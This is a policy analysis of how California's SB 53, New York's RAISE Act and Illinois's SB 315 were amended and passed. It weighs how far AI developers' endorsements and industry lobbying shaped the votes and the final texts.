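SB 53 would almost certainly have passed the legislature without the endorsement. A bill of this kind needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 21 in the 40-member Senate, and SB 53 got 59 and 29. The endorsement was necessary only if, in less than a week, it won over at least 19 of the Assembly members who voted yes or at least nine of the senators who did.

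The votes show no sign of a shift on that scale. The Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–1 ten days before Anthropic's endorsement, and the privacy committee approved it 12–1 three days after. Each vote had one opponent, though the comparison is rough because these were different committees. Senate opposition grew from zero in May to eight in September, presumably because the bill now did much more rather than because of Anthropic's support.

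A year before they passed SB 53, legislators passed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same author, over the objections of several of the largest developers. There is therefore little reason to think that SB 53 needed a developer's public endorsement to pass the same two chambers.

Anthropic might have helped earlier in private, for example by assuring undecided legislators that companies could comply. If it did, there is no public evidence that any votes depended on it.

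### What the companies told Newsom

The governor's signature is the harder question, because SB 1047 failed at that stage. The companies had fewer people to persuade there, and OpenAI had started early. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Without naming SB 53, he proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

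OpenAI would probably have had few new duties under that proposal, because it had already said it would sign the EU code and was working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lehane also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a law that builders often blame for delays. His tone was friendly, and he offered to make OpenAI the first company to sign up to a "California Approach".

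SB 53, as Newsom signed it, gives OpenAI only a small part of what it asked for. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's only if the federal rule is at least as strict, and companies must still publish and follow their safety frameworks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted by Transformer, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to reduce the number of bills, and if so, it failed in this case.

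Meta was warmer. While the bill was still on Newsom's desk, a Meta spokesman told Zeff that SB 53 was a step towards the balanced regulation the company wanted, though it could be improved. Meta had also just launched a political fund, Meta California, which Transformer describes as a vehicle for discouraging AI regulation. Meanwhile, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that represented Google, Meta and Amazon during the SB 1047 fight, was asking Newsom to veto SB 53.

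### Why Newsom signed

Newsom gave his own explanation in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025). He credited the working group's report with providing a roadmap and pointed to the lack of a national framework for AI. He did not name any company. The press release from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), gives the same two reasons and quotes the working group's leaders praising the law.

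Newsom's silence about Anthropic is weak evidence that its endorsement didn't matter, since a governor has obvious reasons to credit his own experts and to avoid saying that he signed a law because a company it regulates approved of it. Wiener's omission of Anthropic is slightly stronger evidence. While Newsom was deciding, Wiener's office aimed a press release at him, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that quoted professors, start-up founders, Common Sense Media and the head of a philanthropic organisation, but not Anthropic. If Wiener had thought that Anthropic's support was what would persuade Newsom, he would probably have put it near the top, although Newsom had surely heard about the endorsement already.

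When Zeff asked Wiener what he would say to Newsom, Wiener appealed to the working group: "The governor laid out a path, and we followed that path." The remark is flattery, but the dates support it. Newsom announced the working group when he vetoed SB 1047, almost a year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Wiener waited for the group's report before adding the bill's main provisions.

The governor's staff also seem to have helped with the text. When Newsom signed, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Nobody changed the bill after 5 September, so that work must have been finished before Anthropic's announcement. This doesn't prove that Newsom had already promised to sign. On 23 September, Wiener said that he had followed the governor's path to reach an agreement and hoped they had reached one. But a governor who has helped shape a bill is much less likely to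 veto it.

The working group's influence can't fully explain the outcome, because the final bill departed from its advice. The legislature dropped the audits, although the group favoured independent evaluation, and used a threshold based on company size, which the group had cautioned against. The group's report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign something close to an idea he had rejected a year before. It also made the bill harder for critics to attack, since Fei-Fei Li, the best known of the group's leaders, had opposed SB 1047.

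The milder text clearly helped as well. Wiener said that SB 1047 was a liability law, which "didn't fly", and SB 53 is a transparency law. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, called SB 53 a victory for reasonable voices. This effect is hard to separate from the working group's influence, because the group's report was one reason the text was milder.

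Federal inaction alone is a less satisfying explanation, since Congress hadn't passed an AI safety law in 2024 either. But the prospect of one had faded by September 2025. In the veto message, Newsom could point to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. Since then, the Trump administration had turned from safety towards growth, and Congress had considered stopping states from regulating AI at all. Newsom, a possible presidential candidate, may also have enjoyed showing that California could pass an AI safety law when the federal government wouldn't.

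Advocates have a reasonable claim to a different kind of credit. They had campaigned for years, as Economic Security California Action pointed out after the signing. On 24 September, a coalition of more than 20 groups wrote to Newsom that governments had failed to regulate social media in time and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* and KQED.

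Pressure from advocates probably can't explain why Newsom signed in 2025 after vetoing in 2024, because they campaigned hard both times. But they may still have been necessary. Newsom convened a working group because of SB 1047, and without sponsors willing to try again, there might have been no bill for him to sign. Wiener might have tried again without them, since he had first heard about the problem from people in the industry and had already spent a good deal of political capital on it.

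### How much difference could Anthropic have made?

Just before the endorsement, Ball told Transformer that he was roughly 75% confident that SB 53 would pass and be signed into law by the end of September. Newsom had until mid-October to decide, so the chance of the bill becoming law at all was presumably a bit higher.

Suppose the chance of success without Anthropic's endorsement was 0.75. Even if the endorsement made success certain, the probability that it was necessary would be (1 − 0.75) / 1, or 0.25. If it raised the chance only to 0.85, which seems more realistic for one company's statement, that probability would be about 0.12.

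The 75% figure is one person's guess, and Ball may have expected Anthropic to endorse the bill, in which case the bill's chance without the endorsement was lower. But if its chance with the endorsement was 90%, its chance without it would have to be below 45% for the endorsement to be more likely than not to have been necessary. That seems too pessimistic, given that the bill was mild, a report supported it and the governor's staff were involved in the drafting.

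The endorsement was somewhat more credible because it put Anthropic publicly at odds with its own trade group, TechNet, which opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. KQED wrote at the time that Anthropic's support might help convince Newsom. The endorsement gave him an easy answer to anyone who told him the law would drive AI companies out of the state, which could have mattered if he was wavering.

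The other developers' restraint makes a stronger case for the developers' influence. Wiener told Zeff that some large AI companies weren't supporting SB 53 but were "not at war with it" as they had been with SB 1047. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had campaigned against SB 53 as hard as the industry had fought SB 1047 the year before, Newsom might well have vetoed it too.

Newsom's next big decision on AI makes this more plausible. On 13 October, two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have required companies to make AI companion chatbots safe before offering them to children. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign, though Common Sense Media sponsored the bill and so is not a neutral source. TechNet thanked Newsom for the veto, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With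 Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

Newsom signed SB 53 despite TechNet's objections, so a trade group's opposition wasn't enough by itself to cause a veto. AB 1064 would have restricted a popular product, while SB 53 mostly required companies to describe what they were doing. Companies fight harder against stricter bills, and Newsom may dislike such bills anyway, so we can't tell from these three decisions how much of his caution came from lobbying.

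The industry's restraint seems to have helped SB 53 more than Anthropic's endorsement did. Wiener had obtained much of that restraint by writing a milder bill and then narrowing it. Before Anthropic endorsed the bill, Transformer was already reporting that companies were quieter than in 2024 and were taking their complaints to Wiener's office instead of the newspapers.

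## What changed in the text: late amendments in California and the rewrite in New York

In the summer of 2025, companies complained to Wiener's office about a stricter bill than the one Newsom signed. SB 53 was at its strongest in mid-July, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved it. By 5 September Wiener had narrowed it considerably, and the committee listed thirteen kinds of change he had made "to address opposition concerns". Most of them helped developers, but one of the best known, the cut in fines, also made the law harsher on small mistakes.

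### What SB 53 lost

The biggest loss was the yearly audit. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would also have reported any passages too vague to check. The company would have had to open its records to the auditor, who would have sent the state's attorney general a summary within 30 days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had added the audits, compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams. It chose 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

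The check for vagueness might have been the more useful half, because a company can hardly violate a framework that it has written vaguely enough. Without auditors, the attorney general has to find violations through published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers.

The top fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, but in the July bill the $10 million fine applied only to a company that had knowingly created a serious danger at least once before. Otherwise, the limit was $1 million if the company knew about the violation and it was dangerous, and $100,000 if only one of those was true. If neither was true, as with a report the company didn't know was late, the limit was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix the violation without paying a fine.

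The final law sets a single limit of $1 million per violation, with fines based on severity and no grace period. The maximum fine for the worst repeat offenders is a tenth of what it was, but the maximum for a late report is a hundred times higher. This explains why the trade groups still complained about fines for paperwork errors after what looked like a 90% cut.

In July, the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups, taking the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. This is the clearest sign of a frontier developer's influence on the text, and it dates from two months before Anthropic endorsed the bill. A floor analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the threshold was $500 million by 2 September.

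Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million freed developers between those figures from publishing a safety framework. Developers below the threshold had no duties in the July version, but the final law requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents. The final law is therefore lighter for medium-sized companies and heavier for small ones, at least on paper, since the fines apply only to large developers.

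The changes to incident reporting did more damage. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. Wiener removed the threshold and property damage triggers, and theft now counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Thieves can copy stolen weights and use them months later, so a report made after the injuries gives little warning. The broader rule may be workable, since the July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts unauthorised access to weights whether or not anyone is hurt.

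A less noticed change narrowed the coverage of cyberattacks. The July definition of catastrophic risk covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final definition covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human supervision. An attack that a criminal directs with a model's expert help would normally fall outside it, even if the attack caused a billion dollars of damage.

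Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, instead of sending the state confidential summaries.

In July, the whistleblower protections covered contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members, and developers couldn't use contracts to silence outside firms that assessed catastrophic risks. The final law protects only employees whose job involves critical safety incidents. The committee's staff pointed out that this leaves out red-teamers, the outside testers who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. These testers are among the people most likely to see a problem that a company would rather not disclose.

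Two smaller changes bear on who wanted what. The July version required a framework to describe the company's testing "in specific detail", and the final text requires less. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Department of Technology instead sends recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them.

### Who asked for the changes

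The public record shows who took part in the negotiations but not who asked for which change. At the bill's last committee hearing, on 11 September, Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode said the same about the last round of amendments and said the concerns behind them were in good faith. So Newsom's staff did help shape the text, and at least one of the bill's sponsors publicly defended the result.

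The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, asked Wiener for records of his contacts with industry, but he didn't respond, and legislative officials refused to release them. California's Legislative Open Records Act exempts legislators' correspondence, so the records that would settle the question may never become public.

The same outlet reported, from state lobbying records, that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill it eventually endorsed. This shows that Anthropic was active in Sacramento well beyond its public statement, but not what it wanted. It could have lobbied against the audits, for them, or on a definition that mattered little to others.

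Each side's public statements are more informative. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected by letter on 12 July, four days after Wiener expanded the bill. In September they thanked him for reducing the detail that frameworks must contain, so they had probably asked for that. But they still wanted time to correct violations, which a committee had partly granted in July and the final text removed. They also objected to any threshold based on company size, so they are unlikely to have asked Wiener to raise the bill's threshold. A company with a few hundred million dollars in revenue, or a governor worried about start-ups, would have had more reason to ask.

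The amendments fit Anthropic's public position even less well. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for more detail about tests and for rules that regulators could update, and Wiener had just weakened the bill on both. Anthropic may have said something different in private, but there is no public sign that Wiener made these two concessions for its benefit.

Newsom's office is the most likely reason for the changes as a whole. The privacy committee had unanimously approved even the stricter text, so Wiener was probably more worried about another veto than about getting enough votes. But Newsom's own working group favoured independent evaluation, so it would be a little surprising if his staff wanted the audits removed. They may have been passing on what companies had told them.

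The concessions seem to have softened the opposition somewhat. At the September hearing the trade groups' lobbyists spoke only briefly, and several thanked Wiener for his work. Anthropic's representative gave a name and a position. No other frontier developer spoke, and the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large companies weren't taking a position. He said he couldn't speak for them.

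### The RAISE Act before Hochul

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than SB 53, in June 2025 without waiting for developers to agree. Wiener had not yet added safety frameworks to SB 53. The RAISE Act would have required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have set a rule for how safe a model had to be, which SB 53 never did. Developers could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

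No frontier developer appears to have endorsed the act at that stage. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators supported it, and mentions safety groups, start-ups, venture capital firms and independent experts among the supporters, but none of the large developers. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (Lapowsky, 2025) describes "vehement pushback" from AI companies and the groups that represent them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against the act, though this isn't an official OpenAI position.

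The act therefore can't have depended on a developer's endorsement to pass. This is stronger evidence than anything from California, where Anthropic's support makes the final votes slightly harder to interpret.

But the legislature had already cut important provisions by June, six months before Hochul's decision. As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly independent audit and a public, redacted version of the report. It protected employees and contractors who reported serious risks, and it set fines at up to 5% of a company's spending on computing power to train its frontier models, or 15% for repeat violations. The version that both houses passed, a later print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit requirement or whistleblower section, and it caps fines at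 $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

### Hochul's redraft

New York's governor can take until the end of the year to decide on a bill, so opponents of the RAISE Act had about six months to lobby Hochul. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state in 2025, according to Lapowsky. Some of the money paid for online ads and for text messages warning New Yorkers that the act would destroy jobs.

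Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Bores, the act's author in the Assembly, co-hosted a fundraiser on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul later travelled to San Francisco to raise funds with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC. Both groups had lobbied against the act. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on her decisions.

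In early December, about two weeks before her deadline, Hochul proposed replacing the whole act with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. Two people who had seen the draft described it to Lapowsky. One summed up the governor's message to legislators as take it or leave it, and one thought signing this version would be little different from vetoing the bill. Large developers already had to obey the same rules in California, so copying them would mainly let New York's attorney general enforce them too.

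Hochul signed the original act on 19 December, after the sponsors had agreed to replace it. She wrote in her signing memo that she wanted "certain clarifications" about which dangers companies must report. The resulting chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire article the legislature passed in June and replaces it with a new one.

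The sponsors introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026. It passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original, stricter act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the December signing, so it seems to have been in force for about a week.

### What New York cut and what survived

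The amendment removes both the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. It also removes the attorney general's express power to ask a court to order a company to stop a violation, leaving only fines. The attorney general loses the right to see a company's safety protocol with almost no redactions.

In New York, as in California, the heavier duties now depend on revenue. The original act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, which would have covered a well-funded start-up with no revenue yet.

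The amendment also drops a provision on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this let China off the hook, because DeepSeek had reportedly built models this way, but the complaint is probably overstated. Under the original text, a distilled model could count as a frontier model, but its developer still had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that used distillation to save money might have been exempt anyway.

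The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and it now applies to every frontier developer, large or small. But they had to accept California's definition of an incident. The June version covered theft of weights, unauthorised use of a model and the failure of important safety controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Companies now have to report theft only if it results in death or injury.

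The San Francisco Public Press describes the change as a shift from prevention to forensics. This is mostly right, though companies must still report some cases of a model deceiving its developer even if no one has been hurt. The 72-hour deadline is faster, but it covers fewer incidents and often takes effect later in the course of events, so it helps less than it seems to.

| | SB 53, mid-July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 |
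|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million, for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Heavier duties depend on | More than $100 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $100 million spent on training | More than $500 million in revenue |
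| Theft of weights | Always an incident | Only if someone dies or is hurt | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Only if someone dies or is hurt |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees working on critical safety incidents | None | None |

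The sponsors also won provisions that were not in the draft Lapowsky described. That draft capped all fines at $1 million, while the amendment allows $3 million for repeat violations. The amendment also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write regulations and consider requiring further disclosures. California has no equivalent, so New York's law, unlike SB 53, could become stricter without another vote if the office uses its powers.

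In a few places the new text is stricter than the original. It requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The threshold for a catastrophe falls from 100 deaths or injuries to more than 50. The original act also protected developers when someone else used their model to do harm, unless the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the harm was a foreseeable and probable consequence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the new text removes this protection and that both states now use a broader standard.

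The frameworks and transparency reports are now identical in the two states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In his January address, Newsom boasted that New York had adopted California's approach.

### Does New York require audits?

The statute that Hochul signed in New York does not require a yearly independent audit, although several accounts say that New York's measure does or did. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says that the signed statute includes one and calls it a major difference from SB 53. The California committee's staff had made the same claim about New York in July 2025 to argue for adding audits to SB 53.

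The mistake probably comes from reading an early version of the bill. The California analysis cites a print of the RAISE Act that predates the final one, and the audit requirement had been removed by the time both houses voted. The 2026 amendment doesn't restore it. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses outside assessors and say in each transparency report how far they were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise concludes that the law leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer.

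The new office can consider extra reporting or publication requirements. That might let the office demand more information about outside tests, but it probably does not let the office make companies hire auditors.

New York's legislators had taken out the audits by June, so neither Hochul nor the lobbying campaign of late 2025 was responsible for their absence. It isn't clear who persuaded the legislators to remove them.

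### Did industry dictate the text?

The San Francisco Public Press presents the two laws as the result of a lobbying campaign that moved from one coast to the other. The timing supports this, and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act in New York's Senate, said that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

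But Hochul's draft went further than at least one industry group had asked. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's draft did not reflect those preferences. If Tech:NYC had written the draft, it would presumably have kept the wording it liked. The sources were anonymous and clearly disliked the draft, so they had some reason to make it look extreme, but this would be an odd detail to invent. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

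Industry may still have had influence. Tech:NYC is only one trade group, and others may have cared more about the same rules applying in every state than about any particular clause. Hochul may also have guessed what would placate Silicon Valley and gone further than needed, which would be the anticipatory influence that Dür warned about.

Hochul may also have preferred California's text for a more ordinary reason, which is that she expected a fight over federal preemption. In the week of the redraft, President Trump said that he would sign an executive order for "One Rulebook" on AI, and some people were suggesting SB 53 as a model for a national standard. It would be harder to accuse New York of adding to a patchwork of state laws if it used a text that the largest state had already adopted and that developers were already preparing to follow. Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office insisted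 on California's approach, and said that he and his colleagues "could not get them to see our point of view".

Gounardes defended the deal as a practical compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the outcome but that the fight over AI safety had just begun, and he planned to return to the parts he had lost. He had done something similar before, on social media and children's online safety. A sponsor has an obvious interest in describing a defeat this way. But Hochul could have vetoed the act, and her office had shown little interest in the original text, so the sponsors were probably choosing between the amended law and no law. The amended law gave them a 72-hour deadline, a regulator and a second attorney general who can enforce the rules.

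Once Hochul had signed the original act, the legislature could also have refused to pass the amendment, which would have left the stricter law in force. Nobody seems to have considered this seriously. Gounardes's spokesman said that if the amendment hadn't passed by 19 March, legislators would not be doing their jobs. Breaking the agreement would have made Hochul much less willing to sign the next bill on a promise of later amendments.

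### How the two states compare

In both states, legislators voted for a stricter text before frontier developers had agreed to it, and later changes brought it closer to what developers could accept. In California, Wiener made his concessions before the final votes, so nobody can be sure that the July version of SB 53 would have passed the full Assembly. In New York, both houses had already passed the stricter text when Hochul replaced it. New York is therefore better evidence that a legislature will pass a demanding AI safety bill without a frontier developer's support, and that the governor is the harder obstacle.

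The rewrite in New York did not depend directly on an endorsement, since no developer seems to have offered one in exchange for it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 may have helped indirectly, because it meant Hochul could use a text that a leading developer had already called workable. But SB 53 had also been signed into law in the industry's home state by then, and she would probably have used it even without Anthropic's endorsement.

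Because Hochul copied SB 53, the concessions made in California also applied in New York. Whoever persuaded Wiener to limit reports of stolen weights to cases where someone is hurt also changed New York's law, without necessarily lobbying anyone in Albany. One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 was always meant to be a floor for AI regulation and had suddenly become the ceiling. The copying could also have helped the advocates. If Wiener had managed to keep the audits in September, the text Hochul copied in December would have included them, and she would have had to remove them herself.

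## Illinois and Massachusetts: when developers split from their trade groups

In July 2026, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill with the audit requirement in it, while several trade groups opposed it. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 only after Wiener removed its audit requirement, so Illinois is a better test of whether developers' support helps a stricter rule pass.

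### How the audits got into the bill

Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that SB 315 began in February as a different bill, SB 3261. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, sponsored it, and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored a House version, HB 4705. The Secure AI Project backed the bill from the start, and Anthropic supported it by mid-April. According to Munis (2026), writing at that time in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, SB 3261 would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and to report dangerous incidents. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

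That month legislators discussed nearly four dozen AI bills at two long hearings. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that they also negotiated in private with companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists in the state capital. On 13 May senators announced a package of eight bills centred on SB 315, which included the audits from that day. Munis doesn't mention audits in SB 3261, so the negotiators may have added them during the spring, though a short news story could easily have left them out.

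The child protection provisions were gone. Edly-Allen said she had switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations, but she didn't say whose they were. Anthropic had supported the stricter version, so the red lines were probably someone else's. They may have been OpenAI's, since it was backing a bill that limited developers' liability, but other companies or senators could equally have objected.

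OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 became public in the week of the announcement. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, issued a statement of support on 13 May, and an Anthropic lobbyist told the Senate Executive Committee that the company also supported the bill. Anthropic later said it was the first AI lab to support it. That is fair if its support for SB 3261 counts, but the two companies came out in support of SB 315 itself at most a few days apart.

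In committee, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments the following week set out who could do an audit, what it should include and how to protect companies' secrets. They also pushed a deadline back from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law created no new civil liability. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) attributes these changes to requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, and does not list OpenAI among them. So an outside group and a frontier developer both helped to edit the text.

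The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May. The House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, as The X Radio reported, two weeks after the announcement.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework and makes the disclosures that the law requires. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor doesn't test how dangerous a model is or judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. A company that follows a weak framework should therefore pass. After the audit, the company must publish a redacted version of the report, according to an Illinois Senate Democrats press release.

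Vague frameworks are another problem. The NYU centre cites a promise that a company "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't meaningfully check this, because a company that never asked anyone would still be keeping the promise.

It's also not clear who will do the audits. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, said companies could use the four big accounting firms or small research organisations such as METR and Transluce, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The accountants know how to audit and the researchers know AI, but few organisations have much experience of both.

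Several trade groups, including NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditing expertise. This reply seems right about auditors and methods but is less convincing about safety standards, which experts still dispute. However, the audit largely avoids that problem because it holds each company only to its own framework.

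### What an endorsement takes away from a trade group

A trade group has less claim to speak for the regulated companies once some of them have endorsed the rule. On the morning of the House vote, the Chamber of Progress wrote to legislators asking them to oppose SB 315. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that the bill would force companies to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the auditors would examine, had already testified in favour. TechNet also objected, but no House member voted against the bill.

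OpenAI's endorsement was especially awkward for the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, argued that audits would spoil the plan for three states to follow the same framework, but OpenAI, the plan's best-known supporter, had just accepted them. Kudon also said that audits would be expensive for start-ups, though the requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He responded that this isn't much money in a fast-growing industry, so the law could reach more companies over time.

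Some industry opposition continued despite the endorsements. The Chamber of Progress lists Google and Amazon as partners, and Google's models are among those the law was meant to cover. The trade groups could therefore still say they spoke for part of the regulated industry, though not all of it.

### Would SB 315 have passed anyway?

Some version of the bill probably would have passed without the developers' endorsements. A bill needs 30 votes in the Illinois Senate, where Democrats held 40 seats, and 60 in the House, where they held 78. The endorsements were necessary in the final votes only if they won over at least 23 of the senators who voted yes, or at least 51 of the House members who did.

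At least 12 Senate Republicans voted for the bill. The endorsements may have reassured them, but the amendments explain their votes at least as well, since Senate Republicans had asked for some of the changes and Curran's stated complaint was about who could be an auditor.

Pritzker announced on the day of the House vote that he would sign, and he spoke of holding Big Tech accountable. He wasn't advertising the bill's support from two of the largest AI companies, although he may have been glad to have it. Both chambers had passed the bill with more than the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto. Legislators often hesitate to override a governor of their own party, but Pritzker still had less power to demand a rewrite than Hochul had in New York.

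A better argument that the endorsements mattered is that the legislature had little time. When Moore wrote about the bill on 14 May, the session had about two weeks left, and it was unclear whether the two chambers would agree. House Democrats had their own working group on AI and a stricter bill to consider. If OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly fought the audits, the dispute could easily have lasted beyond the end of May. The endorsements may therefore have determined when the bill passed, even if it would have passed eventually without them.

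Support from two developers may also have saved the audits in Illinois. No frontier developer had publicly backed the audits that California and New York dropped. The delay of Illinois's audits to 2028 doesn't explain their survival by itself, since California dropped its audits even though they wouldn't have started until 2030.

But other things had changed by May 2026. Anthropic had said its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. Wisor testified that three leading developers had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Transformer mentioned two new polls showing overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing. Illinois legislators could also start from a text that two states had already adopted, which left them more time to argue about the one big addition.

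Suppose the audits had a 90% chance of becoming law with both endorsements and a 50% chance with neither. By the formula used earlier, the probability that they needed the endorsements is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.90, or about 0.44. If the chance without the endorsements was only 30%, that probability rises to 0.67. These numbers are guesses, but either scenario would be hard to rule out. SB 315 probably would have passed without the endorsements, but its audits may well have depended on them.

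### OpenAI's reversal

A month before it endorsed SB 315, OpenAI was supporting a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced it on 4 February, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, even if a model had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety plan and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Munis notes that the bill had no means of enforcing the plan.

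OpenAI testified for SB 3444, which drew harsh criticism. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind, so a test of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who had worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic also opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

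OpenAI at first defended SB 3444. A spokesperson told WIRED that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company changed its position in mid-May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote to the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align safety rules across the country, and had said nothing about liability. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, later called its blanket support an oversight.

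This is hard to believe in full. The liability protection was the most striking provision in SB 3444, and the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI may have wanted the protection and given it up when the criticism became too damaging. It didn't give up much, though, because experts had already told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

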